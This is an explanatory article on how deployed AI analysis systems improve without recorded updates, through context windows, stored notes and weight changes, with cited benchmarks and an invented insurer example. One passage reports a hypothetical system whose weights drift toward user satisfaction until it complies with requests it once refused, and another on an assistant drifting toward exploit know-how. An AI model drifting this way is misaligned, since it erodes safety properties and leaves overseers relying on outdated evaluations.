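# How a deployed AI analysis model can gain capability from new data without a recorded update

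## What can change in a deployed model when nobody updates it?

An analysis model is an AI model that an organisation deploys to interpret material such as reports, filings, logs or records. Organisations usually test such a model before they accept it, then rely on the test result until a new version arrives. The result remains reliable as long as nothing important changes between versions. However, many current products keep some of the new material the model handles each day, and that material affects later answers. The product can then get better at its job, or at some other job, without a new release. Researchers study this as *continual learning*, though they do not all use the term in the same way.

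In an invented example, an insurer buys a product that reads accident reports and answers questions about them. When the insurer's staff test it at acceptance, it answers 120 of 200 questions correctly (60 per cent). Six months later, it answers 146 of the same 200 correctly (73 per cent). The staff enter every new version and its date in a change log, which has no entries for those six months. Part of the rise may be due to chance, since such products do not always give the same answer twice, but in this example most of it is real.

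The insurer bought a *system*, which consists of a large language model, its instructions, its tools, any stored material and the software that connects them. The model takes in text and produces text in reply. Training sets its *weights*, the numbers inside it that determine how it responds to an input. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in January 2026 that developers freeze the weights of a frontier model when they deploy it, so a user who praises an answer in a chat does not alter them. The insurer's test measured the whole system, but its change log may cover only the model if the people who keep it think in terms of model versions.

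The rest of the system can change more. A model works from a *context window*, the text and other input that it can take into account at one time. When an analyst pastes in an accident report and asks five questions about it, the earlier questions and answers normally stay in the window, so the model can use them when it produces its fifth answer. A *session* is a series of exchanges that share one window. Many systems also have an *external store* of notes, documents or written-down skills, which the system can search and in some designs write to. According to Transformer, chat products that seem to remember their users save information in a separate database and look it up when needed.

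A *recorded update* is a change to any of these parts that someone has logged with a version and a date.

### The state of a system

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a preprint of May 2026, give a compact way to think about this. They treat a system's answer as a random draw from a probability distribution, which in slightly simplified notation is

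p(y | z, x).

Here x is the input, such as a test question and the report it concerns, and y is a possible answer. The accumulated state, z, is everything the system carries forward from earlier use: previous inputs and outputs, memories and the weights. After each exchange, an update rule computes a new z from the old one, the latest input and output, and any feedback. How much of z the rule can change depends on how the engineers built the system.

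In a frozen system, the rule never changes z from its starting value. The same question therefore always has the same distribution of answers, no matter who asks it or when. Individual answers can still differ because each is drawn at random from that distribution.

In the insurer's test, the system in state z answers question i correctly with probability q<sub>i</sub>(z), so its expected score is the sum of q<sub>i</sub>(z) over the 200 questions. If z, the questions, the supporting material and the scoring all stay fixed, that sum cannot change, and any difference between the two test runs is due to chance. If the rise from 120 to 146 is not due to chance, then either z or the test has changed. A change log lists only the changes to z that somebody made deliberately and recorded, so it omits any that the update rule made automatically.

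It helps to split z in two, as the CLE Team do in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a paper that introduces a test of whether AI agents improve with experience. They write θ for the weights, s for whatever the system retains outside the weights, and e for the experience available at a given step. One update is then

(θ<sub>n+1</sub>, s<sub>n+1</sub>) = U<sub>n</sub>(θ<sub>n</sub>, s<sub>n</sub>, e<sub>n</sub>),

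where n counts the updates and U is the update rule. When the developer has frozen the model, the right-hand side comes out as (θ<sub>n</sub>, s<sub>n+1</sub>): the weights stay as they were and the retained material changes. An engineer at the insurer could compare the weights file from the acceptance test with today's, find every byte identical, and still have learned nothing about s.

If two branches of the insurer install the same version on the same day and feed it different accident reports, their systems may differ measurably six months later, even though both still have the same version number. For this reason, Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators should study how a system changes over time as well as its state at release.

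### Where a change can sit, and for how long

The same paper sorts systems by the part that adapts.

| Level | What can change through use | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing; the system handles each query independently | Not applicable |
| In-context | The contents of the context window | Until the session ends |
| Storage-based | Entries in an external store | Across sessions, until someone or some process removes or overwrites the entry |
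| Parameter-based | The weights, or other settings such as how the system's models connect | Across sessions, until a later change undoes it |

Suppose an analyst at the insurer works through thirty reports from one repair firm in a single session. By the afternoon, the system may handle that firm's abbreviations well. If it adapts only in context, it loses the skill when the session ends, and a test that opens a new session for every question will not detect it. So in-context adaptation alone cannot explain the insurer's second score, unless the staff ran the test in one long session. If the system also saves a note about the abbreviations to its store, the note will still be there the next morning and perhaps six months later.

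Fazl Barez's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of change at the parameter-based level. A coding assistant adjusts its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, so after six months its weights differ from the ones the evaluators tested. Barez judged in January 2026 that this kind of continual learning had not yet arrived at scale in frontier models. If he was right, a buyer of an ordinary commercial product at that time had more reason to suspect a change in the store than in the weights.

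Real systems combine the levels, and the borders between them are partly a matter of convention. Text that a system fetches from a store ends up in the context window, so the two levels look alike during use. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) classifies such material by where it persists, so a fetched note still belongs to the store even while it is in the prompt. Classifications also differ for agents that can rewrite the program that runs them. Pacchiardi and colleagues place a change to an agent's own architecture under the parameter-based level, whereas *Continual Learning Exam* reserves θ for the parameters of the main model and puts what lies outside that model in s. "Parameter-based" can therefore cover more than changes to the weights, and someone reading a supplier's description of its product would benefit from asking which part is meant.

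It also matters whether a store or a set of weights belongs to one user or is shared by everyone. With a shared store, a note left by one analyst's session affects the answers all the others get.

The levels are ordered by how long a gain lasts, and a lasting gain may well be smaller than a temporary one. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models in several setups, from simply accumulating material in the context window to using dedicated memory systems. It used a measure of gain meant to separate what a system had learned from what it could already do. Simply accumulating material in the context window worked better than the dedicated memory systems.

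Pacchiardi and colleagues leave out one-off changes, such as a user fine-tuning a model (training it further on chosen examples) or a supplier releasing a new version. These are updates in the ordinary sense, but the insurer's log can still be empty if the supplier swaps in a new version without telling anyone. Barez remarks that outsiders have little insight into how often suppliers do this.

### What a higher score may reflect

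Changes differ in kind as well as in location. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. They add factual knowledge, meaning particular pieces of information such as a customer's billing record, and affordances, meaning the tools, permissions and connections that let a system act. A change in any of these four can raise a test score.

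In the invented example of the insurer, the staff review the 26 extra correct answers, and for simplicity no answer that used to be right has become wrong. Seven of the questions concern the terms of one client's fleet contract, which a colleague saved to the store in March. The system now has information it lacked before, but it is useful for hardly any questions except those about that contract. Six questions ask for totals over long tables of repair costs. In April the IT department gave the system permission to run a spreadsheet program, but filed this under access rights, so it never reached the change log. On five more questions, the system used to reply that the report did not support a conclusion about fault, but now it gives an answer. It may have been able to do so all along, in which case only its readiness to answer has changed.

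The remaining eight questions require the system to reconcile contradictory witness statements in reports it had never processed, without any new tool. They are the best candidates for a capability in the strict sense, and they account for four of the thirteen percentage points.

These distinctions are not sharp. A single contract term is plainly a fact, but a few thousand facts about how vehicles fail in collisions begin to look like expertise, and Pacchiardi and colleagues count proficiency in a particular domain as a capability. Barez's coding assistant is a similarly ambiguous case. It learns from security researchers who discuss software vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons, and ends up better informed about how to exploit them. Barez calls this capability drift, though each thing the assistant picked up could also be described as a piece of information. Whether the improvement carries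 over to cases that the stored material does not cover probably matters most in practice. *Continual Learning Exam* makes a related point about existing tests of office assistants. A system that retains material between tasks can carry on with its work, but retention alone does not establish that it has become more capable.

After April, the insurer's system can total a long table because it has access to a tool, even though the model inside it is no better at arithmetic. Anyone worried about what the system might do should count that as a gain in capability. The cause still matters for the remedy, since the IT department can withdraw a permission in minutes.

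Changes in propensity can be the most misleading for a test of ability. Barez describes a hypothetical system whose weights adapt to user satisfaction. Users who push back against a refusal often have a good reason, so over thousands of exchanges the system becomes more willing to comply. It would then score higher on a test containing questions it once refused, even though it had gained no new ability and had partly lost a safety property. This could happen without an attacker or carelessness on anyone's part.

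The simplifying assumption about wrong answers also has to be dropped eventually, because a net gain of 26 correct answers could consist of 34 gained and eight lost. The changes Pacchiardi and colleagues expect include specialisation in one domain at the expense of others, and improvement in one ability that also raises apparently unrelated ones. As an example of the second, they report that including computer code in a model's initial training data improves its reasoning in ordinary language. That evidence comes from training before release, so it shows that such spillovers happen in models of this type, but not how often ordinary use would produce them.

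### What counts as continual learning

Barez uses "continual learning" only for changes to the weights. He writes that when a chatbot recalls a user's name or reads an uploaded file, it is looking something up and the model does not change. Transformer makes the same distinction and compares such a chatbot to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body instead.

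Pacchiardi and colleagues also count changes to context and storage. Subramani, Arike and colleagues do the same in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of forum posts from 2026. They call an agent a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment, whether to its weights, context window, memory banks, tools or the program around the model. They treat persistence as a matter of degree, so learning within a very long context qualifies, but as a weaker form than a lasting change of weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* bases its framework on the idea that an agent can keep learning while its base model stays unchanged.

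The difference is partly historical, and *Continual Learning Exam* sets out both usages. The older one comes from research on neural networks, where work in 1989 showed that training a network on new material could overwrite what it had learned before. Researchers wanted to change the weights without such losses. The wider usage developed after 2020, when large language models proved able to pick up tasks from examples in their context, and after 2023, when agents began to keep lessons from one task for the next. The two camps are not very far apart, since Barez also co-wrote the paper by Pacchiardi and colleagues, which appeared four months after his post.

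The choice of words does matter, though, and the main argument for the narrow usage is that changes to weights are harder to reverse. Barez points out that if a system retrieves a harmful document, someone can delete the document. If the same content has gone into the weights, removing it requires altering the model's parameters, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* agrees that setting expiry dates, tracing origins and deleting content are all substantially harder for weights than for entries in a store, because training spreads an experience over many parameters. An organisation that kept a copy of the old weights can restore it, but then it loses everything the model has learned since, good and bad.

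Information in a system's stored notes can be hard to remove completely. Systems that manage their own notes also summarise and merge them, and a summary may preserve the substance of a report after someone has deleted the report. Deleting a single note is easy, but finding every note derived from it may be hard, and both tracing and deletion take more work as the store grows.

The wider usage is also justified, because an acceptance test can go out of date without any change to the weights. If only the insurer's store has grown, the system has learned nothing by Barez's definition, and a log of weight changes would correctly be empty. Yet the system would answer 146 questions where it once answered 120. The wider usage is therefore safer for noticing a gain, since it directs attention to every part of z. The narrow usage becomes important when the insurer decides what to do about the gain.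 If the new answers to the eight questions about conflicting witnesses come from notes, the staff can remove the notes and run the test again. If they come from changed weights, the staff can restore the old weights or keep the new ones.

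## How does reading new material improve a model within one session?

A model can give better answers in the afternoon than in the morning even if it has saved no notes and its weights have not changed, as with the repair firm's abbreviations. Researchers call this *in-context learning* when the improvement comes from material in the context window. Brown, Mann and colleagues made it widely known in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which showed GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, picking up tasks such as translation from a few worked examples in its prompt.

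### From the page to the answer

A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. In a *transformer*, the design behind most current language models, each block has an *attention* layer, which combines information from different tokens. The block then processes each token's vector separately with a small neural network called a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP).

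Suppose the analyst asks what "RR" means in the thirty-first report. The attention layer computes a *query* vector from each token of the question, and a *key* and a *value* vector from every token in the window. It multiplies a query by each key to get a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and averages the values using those weights. If an earlier report has the line "RR bumper, labour 0.5 h", the keys from that line may score highly, and the values from that line then make up much of the average. The MLP therefore receives a different vector than it would if the window held only the question.

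Researchers call these intermediate vectors *activations*. The difference carries through the remaining blocks, and the model then computes a probability for each possible next token.

### Why the changed answer tends to be better

None of this explains why the new answer should be an improvement. There are three main accounts, and they overlap.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for the answer in attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each attention layer. Some heads complete repeated patterns. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, an *induction head* raises the probability of B. This takes two heads in successive layers. The first adds information to each token's vector about the token before it. The induction head then finds an earlier token whose preceding token matches the current one,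 and copies that earlier token. In small models, these heads form during a short stretch of training, and the models become much better at using earlier text at the same time. Removing the heads makes small models worse at using earlier text. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational. Some heads also match similar text, such as a phrase and its translation, so the mechanism is not limited to verbatim copying. On this account, context should help most when it contains something close to the answer.

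Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the training data. A model trained on many kinds of text has in effect met many tasks, and the context is evidence about which of them it now faces. Its prediction is then an average over tasks:

p(answer | context, question) = Σ p(answer | task, context, question) × p(task | context, question),

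where the sum runs over the possible tasks. Suppose "RR" could stand for "rear right" or "remove and refit", and training has left the model 80 per cent inclined towards "rear right". Each report from this firm uses the letters in a way that is three times as likely if they mean "remove and refit". The probability of that reading goes from 20 per cent to 43 per cent after one report, 69 per cent after two and 87 per cent after three. By the fifth it is 98 per cent, and further reports add almost nothing. So this account predicts quick gains that soon level off. It also predicts trouble with tasks that training never covered. Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial text and found that accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but that the models failed on kinds of text outside the training mixture.

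The remaining account compares reading with training. Developers train a model by *gradient descent*: they measure its error on some examples and move the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Take a model that predicts y = wx, with w starting at zero. One step of size η on examples (x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>) under squared error gives w = η Σ y<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>, so the prediction for a new x is

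η Σ y<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>x).

An attention layer can compute the same sum if it uses the x<sub>i</sub> as keys, the y<sub>i</sub> as values and x as the query, and skips the step that makes the attention weights add up to one. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), x = 3 and a step size of 0.2, chosen to make the result exact, the sum is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which matches the rule y = 2x. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023) that a transformer's parameters can be set to do this, and that small transformers trained on such regression problems end up with parameters close to these.

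*Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text. The two processes reacted differently to the order of the examples and changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. The evidence that in-context learning resembles gradient descent is therefore strongest for small models built to demonstrate it.

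### The effect of context written as a change of weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove a narrower result that holds for far more models. For any given question, the context has the same effect on a transformer block as a small, specific change to the block's weights.

Write a for what the attention layer passes on when the window holds only the question, and a<sub>C</sub> for what it passes on when the window also holds the context. The first layer of the MLP multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. The task is to find a change ΔW such that the altered layer, given only the question, produces what the original layer produces with the context:

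(W + ΔW) a = W a<sub>C</sub>.

With δ = a<sub>C</sub> − a, subtracting W a from both sides leaves ΔW a = W δ. Many matrices satisfy this. The smallest, in the sense that the squares of its entries have the lowest sum, is

ΔW = (W δ) aᵀ / ‖a‖²,

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying by a confirms that it works, since aᵀa = ‖a‖². Any other solution is this one plus a matrix N with N a = 0. The rows of N are then at right angles to a, and the rows of ΔW are all multiples of a, so adding N can only make the total larger. A matrix whose rows are all multiples of a single row has *rank one*, which is the lowest rank a matrix can have without being zero.

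A small example uses vectors of two numbers. The question has the value vector (1, 1), and one token of context has the value vector (4, 1). Without the context, a = (1, 1). With it, suppose attention puts a weight of 2/3 on the context token and 1/3 on the question, so that

a<sub>C</sub> = 2/3 × (4, 1) + 1/3 × (1, 1) = (3, 1), and δ = (2, 0).

Let W have the rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). Then W δ = (2, 4) and ‖a‖² = 2, so ΔW has the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). The original layer with the context gives W a<sub>C</sub> = (3, 7). The altered matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (4, 3), and multiplying it by (1, 1) also gives (3, 7). The rest of the block therefore receives the same numbers and produces the same result in both cases.

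The change fits only the question it was worked out for. If another question has the value vector (2, 0) and attention puts half its weight on the same context token, the layer should produce (3, 6.5), but the matrix altered for the earlier question gives (4, 8). Dherin and colleagues conclude that in a general transformer no single fixed change of weights can exactly replace a context. They can approximate a context with one change fitted to many questions, and in a one-layer model this approximation worked better on new questions as the number of fitted questions grew to 100.

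The theorem has few assumptions. The vector a must not be zero, and the attention output must feed into an ordinary layer of weights. Real transformer blocks also have a skip connection, which carries each token's vector past the attention layer. With this connection, the context corresponds to a rank-one change of weights plus a change to an added vector. Dherin and colleagues extend the result to stacks of such blocks. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) also derives a rank-one update in a more general setting, but leaves models trained on language to future work. The equivalence is purely mathematical, so no computer carries out the change and the weights file stays the same.

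Because the assumptions are so weak, the result applies equally to an untrained model and to a context of gibberish, so it cannot explain why context helps. For that, Dherin and colleagues rely on experiments with transformers trained on linear regression. Giving such a model examples in context reduced its error in a similar way to fine-tuning it on the same examples, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. They also rewrite the token-by-token changes as steps of gradient descent, though they concede that any series of additive changes can be written in that form.

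In practical terms, a full context window can do to one answer what an edit to the weights would have done.

### From a few examples to thousands

Early studies gave models only a handful of examples because little more would fit in the context window. Once windows reached a million tokens, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) could give Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of examples in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*. Scores rose on a wide range of tasks, including translation from English into Kurdish, which improved by about 4.5 per cent as the number of examples increased from one to nearly a thousand. On an artificial task involving long strings of binary digits, accuracy was still rising with thousands of examples, and the model outperformed a small transformer trained from scratch on twenty times as much data.

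In one experiment, they gave the model statements about finance to label as positive, neutral or negative, but rotated the labels so that each word had the wrong meaning. The model mostly kept to the ordinary meanings when it had a few examples, but with many it adopted the new ones and came close to its normal accuracy. This result fits both theories equally well: the Bayesian one, in which enough evidence overrides a strong prior, and the comparison with gradient descent. A long session can therefore teach a model a convention that contradicts its training.

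More examples did not always help. When the model wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles, its scores fell after about 50 examples, and some summaries contained invented dates.

A model that follows the examples in its context will also follow bad ones. *When Context Misleads* (2026) introduces a test of whether a model can still answer correctly when its context suggests a false rule. Among the Qwen3 base models, larger ones were better at ordinary in-context learning but worse at resisting a misleading context, and most of the misleading effect came from the worked examples. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered correctly in only 13.56 per cent of cases. If the repair firm habitually records the wrong cause of damage, a system that has read thirty of its reports may be more likely to repeat the mistake in the thirty-first.

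### A language from a grammar book

The best-known demonstration of learning from supplied material uses Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) collected a linguist's grammar of the language, a bilingual word list and a few hundred translated sentences, then asked models to translate new sentences using only this material. They scored the results from 0 to 100 with chrF, which measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference version. The best model scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 from English into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

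Those models could read only parts of the grammar at once. In 2024 Google's Gemini Team fit all the material into Gemini 1.5 Pro's context window: about 500 pages of grammar, a 2,000-entry word list and some 400 translated sentences. Their technical report, *Gemini 1.5*, describes the model's translations into Kalamang as similar in quality to the human learner's. Many readers concluded that a model could study a grammar and apply it.

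Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested that interpretation in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* They separated a grammar book's explanations from its translated example sentences and gave models one part at a time. Almost all of the improvement came from the translated sentences, and they found no evidence that the explanations helped with translation. Results were similar for Nepali and Guarani. They also fine-tuned a conventional translation model on the translated sentences, and it did about as well as a large language model with the grammar book in its context window. Grammatical information did help with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is well formed.

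The model did gain the ability to translate sentences that it could not translate before, but through something closer to pattern completion than to study. If the same is true of accident reports, thirty worked cases would help the insurer's system more than the claims manual would, although nobody has tested this.

### Tests of learning from supplied documents

A fair test of this kind of learning has to exclude what the model already knew. *Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) defines the value of a context as the expected result with it minus the expected result with a stated baseline in its place, for the same model and task. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison possible with 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts written by experts, including legal systems of invented countries, manuals for new products and tables of experimental data. A model solved less than 1 per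 cent of the tasks without the context, while ten leading models solved 17.2 per cent on average with it, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent.

These figures are low partly because the marking is strict. Each task has about 17 yes-or-no requirements, and an answer counts only if it meets all of them. A companion benchmark, *CL-bench Life* (2026), shows the effect of this rule. It has 405 tasks based on everyday material such as group chats and activity records, and the best model at its release solved 19.3 per cent of them. When Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on it in *Ask Before You Answer*, Grok 4.7 met 74 per cent of the individual requirements but solved only 17.5 per cent of the tasks. Most of its answers were therefore partly right, which may be enough for some of an insurer's purposes and useless for others.

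The latest scores, from September and October 2026, have risen only modestly.

| Model | CL-bench (% solved) | CL-bench Life (% solved) | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4-preview | 27.6 | 21.5 | AllSpark Team |
| Kimi K3 | 27.0 | 20.0 | AllSpark Team |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 17.3 | AllSpark Team |
| Kimi K3 | – | 19.0 | Qi and colleagues |
| Grok 4.7 | – | 17.5 | Qi and colleagues |
| GPT-6-Luna | – | 12.1 | Qi and colleagues |

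The upper rows come from *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026), which leaves the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google out of its comparison. Those models may do better. Qi and colleagues also cite a CL-bench score of 28.1 per cent for GPT-5.1 with a procedure that works out what a correct answer must contain before writing it and checks the answer afterwards.

CL-bench puts everything the model needs in its context window, so a failure is mostly a failure to use that material. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 ignored something in the context in 55 per cent of its failed answers and misapplied something in 62 per cent, with many answers containing both errors. Stronger models ignored less of the context but misapplied it about as much as weaker ones.

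Performance depended heavily on the type of material. Every model solved more than 29 per cent of the tasks that involved applying legal or regulatory provisions, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40 per cent. This qualifies the lesson of Kalamang, because here models did use written rules. Working out a rule from raw observations was much harder, and GPT-5.1 solved only 16.8 per cent of the tasks based on observational data. An organisation can probably expect more from a single session if it gives its system regulations to apply than if it gives it logs and relies on it to find a pattern.

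Much of the difficulty on *CL-bench Life* comes from requirements that the final request does not repeat. In one task, a user pastes in fifty chess games and mentions being uncomfortable with chess notation. Two turns later the user asks which moves would have been better, and all four models that Qi and colleagues tested replied in chess notation. Qi and colleagues then had the models list, before answering, what the request required and what to look up. With this step, a fixed set of instructions and a final check, Grok 4.7's score rose from 17.5 to 28.4 per cent. *From Context to Skills* (2026) reports a comparable effect on CL-bench, where GPT-5.1 rose from 21.1 to 25.8 per cent when it could use written skills that a group of models had drawn from the context beforehand. In both cases the weights and the source material stayed the same, and the improvement came from how the system worked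 through the material.

Developers can also train a model to read new material better. The AllSpark Team took public documents and changed their names, numbers and order so that a model could not answer from memory. In one check, a model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing it, but scored almost zero once the standard had been rewritten. The team kept only questions that a stronger model could answer with the document and mostly could not answer without it. Training on about 10,000 such examples, followed by reinforcement learning (further training that rewards answers for meeting the requirements), raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score on CL-bench from 13.7 to 24.6 per cent. Its factual knowledge hardly changed. So when a supplier replaces the model, the same thirty reports may become more or less useful to the insurer.

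*Continual Learning Bench* supplies experience, in the form of 301 tasks arranged in six sequences, whereas the tests above supply documents. Asawa and colleagues rank twelve systems, and the top two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both rely on accumulated context alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same average gain, 0.241, in Claude Code, a more elaborate program for running the model, but it cost $38.60 instead of $30.43.

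### When the context grows long

Adding more context helps up to a point. Qiu describes a formula that Montgomery and colleagues fitted to three tasks, in which performance rises with the length of the prompt and then levels off, with a penalty once the prompt no longer fits in the context window. But performance can start to fall well before the window is full. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this context rot and list it among the ways continual learning can go wrong. Accuracy peaks and then declines as the accumulated text distracts or confuses the model.

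On CL-bench, every model that Dou and colleagues discuss in relation to input length solved fewer tasks as inputs grew longer. Claude Opus 4.5 declined most, dropping by over 20 per cent between the shortest and longest groups of inputs. The longest group is labelled 120K and above, which can hardly be a token count, since the longest input in the benchmark has 65,000 tokens. The decline therefore appeared at lengths far below what current models accept.

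Qi and colleagues found a much weaker effect on *CL-bench Life*, where contexts run to 170,800 tokens. The share of requirements met was only 1.1 to 4.3 percentage points lower in the longest quarter of contexts than in the shortest, depending on the method. This result is not directly comparable with the earlier one, which counts complete tasks, because missing one more requirement can fail a whole task. The material also differs. A short group chat in which people contradict each other may be harder than a long, orderly manual, so length is probably a poor guide to difficulty unless the documents are of the same kind.

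Longer inputs also tend to come with harder questions, so a benchmark that compares different tasks at different lengths cannot fully separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. The insurer could measure the effect of length more clearly by asking the same questions after five, thirty and a hundred reports, each time in a session that contains nothing else. If the score peaks at thirty, the analyst has a reason to start a new session at that point, although the system then loses whatever it has not saved outside the context window.

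## How do stored notes and documents carry a gain into later sessions?

A system with unchanged weights can carry a gain into later sessions by saving something useful to its external store and fetching it when a similar task arrives.

After the system finishes a task, such as working out a repair cost, the model or a second model reviews the attempt and writes an entry for the store. The entry may be a fact, a worked example or a *skill*, which is a procedure or piece of code that works for a whole class of tasks. When another task arrives, a search program looks for entries that resemble it and adds the best matches to the context window. The model uses them to answer, and the system may then save an entry from this attempt too.

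Many search programs compare meanings. A small model converts each text into an *embedding*, a vector computed so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The program then compares the question's vector q with each entry's vector d by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖).

Here q · d is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two vectors. A value of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The program fetches the entries with the highest values, often only the top few.

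### One stored case at work

Suppose the insurer's system reads a repair report with the line "labour 25 WU, rate £60/h", and an analyst asks for the labour cost. The model treats 25 as hours and answers £1,500. The correct answer is £150, because this firm counts labour in work units, and ten work units make an hour.

Suppose the system had made the same mistake in March, on a report with 40 WU, and an analyst had pointed out that the invoice was for £240. The system then saved a worked case showing that ten WU make an hour, so 40 WU is four hours, and four hours at £60 an hour is £240, which matches the invoice.

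Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the search. Suppose the new question has the vector (2, 1, 2). The store holds the work-unit case at (1, 2, 2), a note on a fleet contract at (2, −2, 1) and a note on witness statements at (1, 2, −2). All four vectors have length 3, so the entries' similarities to the question are 8/9, 4/9 and 0. A program that fetches one entry picks the work-unit case. With that case in its context window, the model divides 25 by ten, gets two and a half hours and answers £150. If someone deletes the entry and asks again in a new session, the answer will probably go back to £1,500.

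Qiu lists four ways in which stored material can fail to help, and each could happen to this entry. It may be in another analyst's private store, where the model can't reach it. A summary may have dropped the detail that ten units make an hour. The search may rank the entry fourth when the system fetches only three. Or the model may have the entry in its context window and not use it.

### Documents that people add and notes that the system writes

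People can also add to a store. If a claims manager uploads a new manual on Monday, the system can answer questions about it on Tuesday. Qiu describes work by Shao and colleagues in which results kept improving as a searchable collection grew. When two models had used the same amount of computing in training, the smaller one with the collection did better in some settings than the larger one without it.

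*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, calls an agent self-evolving when its own observations, actions or feedback update something that it will use again. A system that only searches a fixed collection is therefore outside the survey's main subject.

Whether people upload a document or the system writes its own notes affects both record-keeping and quality. Someone who uploads a manual can say when they did it, whereas a system that writes a note after every task may change its store hundreds of times a day without anyone deciding to. The manual is as accurate as the people who wrote it made it, while a note inherits any mistake in the attempt that produced it. Some stores fall between the two, such as a shared folder where staff save the system's summaries for it to search. People control what goes into the folder, but the system's errors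 still end up there.

### Gains in experiments with unchanged weights

Dynamic Cheatsheet is one of the simplest systems of this kind. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, gave a model a text memory M that it maintained itself. For the i-th task x<sub>i</sub>, the system computes

y<sub>i</sub> = Gen(x<sub>i</sub>, M<sub>i</sub>) and then M<sub>i+1</sub> = Cur(M<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>).

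Gen is the model answering the question, and Cur is the same model with instructions to update the memory. Cur isn't given the correct answer, so it has to judge whether the attempt was good enough to keep. A second version looks up the three most similar earlier tasks and uses them to revise the memory before answering.

The best-known result concerns the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, solved 10 per cent of 100 puzzles with a plain prompt and 99 per cent with the second version of Dynamic Cheatsheet. Early in the run, the model wrote a Python program that tried every combination, then saved it and reused it for later puzzles. With the same instructions but an empty memory, GPT-4o solved 19 per cent, so almost all of the gain came from the memory.

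On other tasks, the instructions account for more of the gain. GPT-4o's score for filling in missing operators in equations rose from 50 to 100 per cent, but it reached 88 per cent with the instructions and an empty memory. On the 30 questions of a 2024 American mathematics competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from seven correct answers to 11 with the better instructions, and to 15 when the memory was added. Asking it each question three times and taking the most common answer left the score at seven, so extra attempts alone do not explain the rise.

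A set of a hundred puzzles of one kind is close to ideal for reusing a stored program. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose only from 12 to 14 per cent, because the model kept doing the arithmetic itself and never saved a general method.

The memory in Dynamic Cheatsheet can fail when the model rewrites all of it after each task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recorded one such failure in *Agentic Context Engineering*. At step 60, the memory held 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step, the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the model had achieved without any memory.

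The ACE system updates its store without rewriting it in full. A *generator* attempts the task, a *reflector* draws lessons from the record of the attempt, and a *curator* turns these lessons into short, separate entries. Ordinary software then adds the entries to the store and removes near-duplicates. Each entry has an identifier and counters for how often it proved helpful or harmful. In the main experiments, one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, played all three roles, so the store could not contain lessons from a stronger model.

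ACE can build its store from training examples before a test or update it during the test. Updating during the test is closer to the insurer's situation. In that arrangement, the system answers each question before updating its store. Its score averages early questions, when the store was nearly empty, with late ones, so the gain by the end of the run may be larger than the average gain.

In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an agent also worked through a stream of tasks, starting with an empty store. For each task, it fetched relevant entries by embedding similarity and added them to its instructions. After the task, a language model judged whether the attempt had succeeded, without access to the correct outcome. New entries recorded strategies worth repeating from successful attempts and warnings from failed ones. Each entry had a title, a one-sentence description and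 the lesson itself.

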